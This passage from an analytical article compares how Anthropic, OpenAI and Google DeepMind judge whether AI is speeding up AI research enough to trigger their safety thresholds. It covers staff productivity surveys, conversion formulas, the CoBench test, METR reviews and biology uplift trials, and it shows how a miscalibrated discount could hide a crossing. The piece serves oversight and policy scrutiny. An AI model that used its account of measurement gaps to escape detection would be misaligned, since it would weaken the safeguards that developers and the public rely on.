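If labor is four times as fast, Anthropic is well below its threshold with an exponent of 0.3 and just above it with 0.7. Even a perfectly accurate staff survey would not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because it can't show how much progress depends on labor. With Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55×, progress falls far short of doubling in every column, so the exponent hardly matters.

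The answer also depends on whether research progress or overall AI progress has to double. With the middle exponent, 4× labor makes research progress 2.14 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.76 times as fast. Anthropic's policy refers to the pace of AI progress, so 4× labor would fall short of the threshold. But Anthropic sometimes describes the same threshold in its system cards as a doubling of progress in AI research and development. If that phrase means research alone, 4× labor would be enough.

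### The dispute over 40×

In Greenblatt's model, labor must accelerate about 5× to double overall progress, while Anthropic's estimate implies about 40×. By Greenblatt's account, the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8×. In Greenblatt's formula, 40× labor would double progress only if the exponent were about 0.25, which is below the range he finds plausible.

Some of this disagreement may come from what each side counts. Anthropic mentions that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, whereas Greenblatt leaves this out of his calculation. He also trusts his formula only for increases below about 30×, because a shortage of computing power might slow progress more severely above that.

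Anthropic might instead mean that the speedup reported in its survey would have to reach 40×, because staff exaggerate. Greenblatt would accept that interpretation if Anthropic stated it clearly. But staff would have to overstate their speedup 7.5-fold for a reported 40× to correspond to a true 5.3×, whereas participants in METR's 2025 trial overstated theirs by a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic did not publish the estimates behind its conversion in the Mythos Preview card, so readers couldn't tell how much of the 40× was an allowance for exaggeration. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its conversion model, even informally, or to let outsiders review it in private.

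He also wanted future surveys to focus on employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting, even if they aren't representative. METR had recommended a larger sample, more precise answer options and neutral wording. A larger sample can't correct a misunderstanding that most respondents share. A small group of informed employees may understand the question better, but they may also have settled opinions about AI timelines that affect their answers.

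### What replaced the survey

Anthropic's later conclusions relied less on reported productivity. In June, it said Claude Mythos 5 was well below the company's human engineers and on the expected trend. In July, it found that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold either, and said the model was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and engineers.

By August, Anthropic was less sure about acceleration. Its risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also looked for acceleration in other fields, sometimes with very little evidence. Its estimate of a 10% acceleration in robotics research came from a single interview, thezvi notes.

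The August report introduced an internal test called CoBench. Anthropic gives a model a snapshot of its code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date, and asks the model to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Another model compares the answer with the cause the engineers found. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic believes a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

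CoBench doesn't rely on estimates of time saved, since it only requires knowing whether the model found the right cause. But the 85% mark is itself a judgment, and diagnosing faults is only part of research. The test is also better evidence of whether a model can replace staff than of whether it can speed up their work. A model that finds 70% of the causes can't replace the engineers, but it might save them so much time that progress doubles.

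In September, Anthropic gave two reasons for concluding that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. Staff who had used the model did not think it was close to replacing them, and internal measures showed no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. The company reported no new productivity survey in its assessment of automated research. It also stopped running the old automated tasks because recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of them.

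The new measures may be better than a survey, but outsiders can't judge them because Anthropic redacted many of them from the public version of its August report. Anthropic also acknowledged that the measures lag behind events, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration. A staff survey doesn't have this problem, because people can notice a change in their daily work long before it leads to a better model.

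METR tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic and expected it to provide more uplift than Mythos Preview, but suspected the earlier 4× figure was an overestimate. METR did not try to produce its own figure or assess how Anthropic converted productivity into progress. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR still relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, so staff judgments continued to inform at least the outside assessment.

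### A one-time jump or a faster pace

Benchmark trends are less subjective than surveys, but people can still disagree about what they mean. In its September card, Anthropic interpreted the jump in capability with Mythos Preview as a one-time upward shift in the trend. Later models had improved at about the old rate, which suggested that AI had not permanently accelerated progress.

METR's October assessment, which also used Anthropic's index, instead found a faster pace since October 2025. Its main figures imply that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the 2× threshold, but the upper end of its confidence interval is 2.4×. This evidence was supposed to be firmer than a staff survey, but it is also consistent with values above and below 2×.

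The two interpretations lead to different conclusions about safeguards. If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, later models can keep improving for some time before Anthropic crosses the threshold. If it began a faster, AI-driven trend, the company may already be close to the threshold.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Other companies also set thresholds for research automation, but base them on different measures. The table compares Anthropic's 2026 policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

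| Company | Acceleration that counts | Automation that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | AI can replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost |
| OpenAI | "Critical" level: a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | "High" level: like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant; "Critical" level: a superhuman research scientist |
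| Google DeepMind | AI progress becomes substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI's "High" level resembles parallel labor acceleration, since it amounts to doubling the staff if the assistants are as useful as the researchers. So a question about headcount fits this threshold better than one about speed. The headcount that OpenAI's researchers would give up for their agents implies a gain of about 1.7×, a little short of doubling.

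The "Critical" level requires much more than Anthropic's threshold. With Greenblatt's middle exponent, fivefold progress would require a labor acceleration of about 34×, slightly beyond the range in which he trusts the formula. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much acceleration counts as substantial. That leaves room for judgment, but outsiders can't tell which survey result or benchmark trend would be enough.

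In 2025, both companies relied heavily on tests of models. OpenAI's tests included 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day. These delays actually happened, so nobody had to estimate them, but a one-day delay may represent an hour of one person's work or a week of a whole team's. Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, the set of machine learning tasks that METR rates at eight hours. High scores show that a model can do well-defined research tasks, but they don't measure how much faster the whole company makes progress.

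### Ratings and trials in biology

Anthropic's biology assessments combine expert judgments with controlled trials. Experts rate how much a model would help someone with a dangerous project, and one level on the scale means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. The median rating for Mythos Preview was at that level. Experts said the model could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. One warned that AI may seem most helpful on unfamiliar subjects partly because people can't recognize its mistakes there.

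In a trial, Anthropic gave some biologists access to Mythos Preview and others only the internet. Those with the model wrote better plans on average, although serious errors remained. Comparing the plans tests whether the model improves the result, which a rating of time saved doesn't measure. The groups were small, however, with 12 people using the model and six using only the internet.

The two kinds of evidence can also be relevant to different thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" certain threat actors. The company conceded that, read literally, this already applied to many models because they made people more productive. The Next Web reports that the threshold now requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so saving experts a lot of time is not enough to meet it.

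The new wording may match the danger better, since an expert who works faster with a model already had the expertise. But Anthropic changed the threshold after acknowledging that its models met a literal reading of the old one. thezvi argues that companies should generally honor a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because they will be tempted to find excuses when they want to release a model.

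### Which way an overestimate errs

If a company accepts an exaggerated speedup figure, it will conclude too early that a model has reached the threshold. It will then pay for security and monitoring before its policy requires them, and may delay useful work. When a threshold is meant as an early warning, reaching that conclusion too early is usually safer than reaching it too late.

The error can reverse if the company knows that staff exaggerate and discounts their answers. Suppose staff reported a labor acceleration of 4× when the true figure was 1.55×. They overstated it by a factor of 2.6, so the company divides every later survey result by 2.6. As the tools improve and their benefits become easier to see, staff overstate their acceleration by a factor of only 1.5. When the true figure reaches 5.3×, which doubles progress under Greenblatt's middle exponent, staff report 8×. The company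 corrects this to 3.1×, calculates that progress is only 1.6 times as fast, and doesn't realize that it has crossed the threshold.

The size of the discount already matters. By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12×. The table applies the middle exponent to that figure, assuming staff meant serial labor acceleration.

| Treatment of the reported 12× | Labor acceleration | Overall AI progress |
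|---|---|---|
| Taken at face value | 12× | 2.9× |
| Divided by 1.5, the error in METR's 2025 trial | 8× | 2.4× |
| Divided by 2.6, the error if 4× really meant 1.55× | 4.6× | 1.9× |

Two of the three results are above the threshold and the third is just below it. However, Anthropic estimated in April that uplift would need to reach about 40×, and 12× is far below that. An informal figure shouldn't decide whether the threshold has been crossed, but this one is high enough to justify measuring some of the work properly. A company that chooses its discount only after seeing the answers can explain away almost any increase. It could avoid this by publishing, before the next survey, the survey question, the discount, the formula and the result that would trigger an outside investigation.
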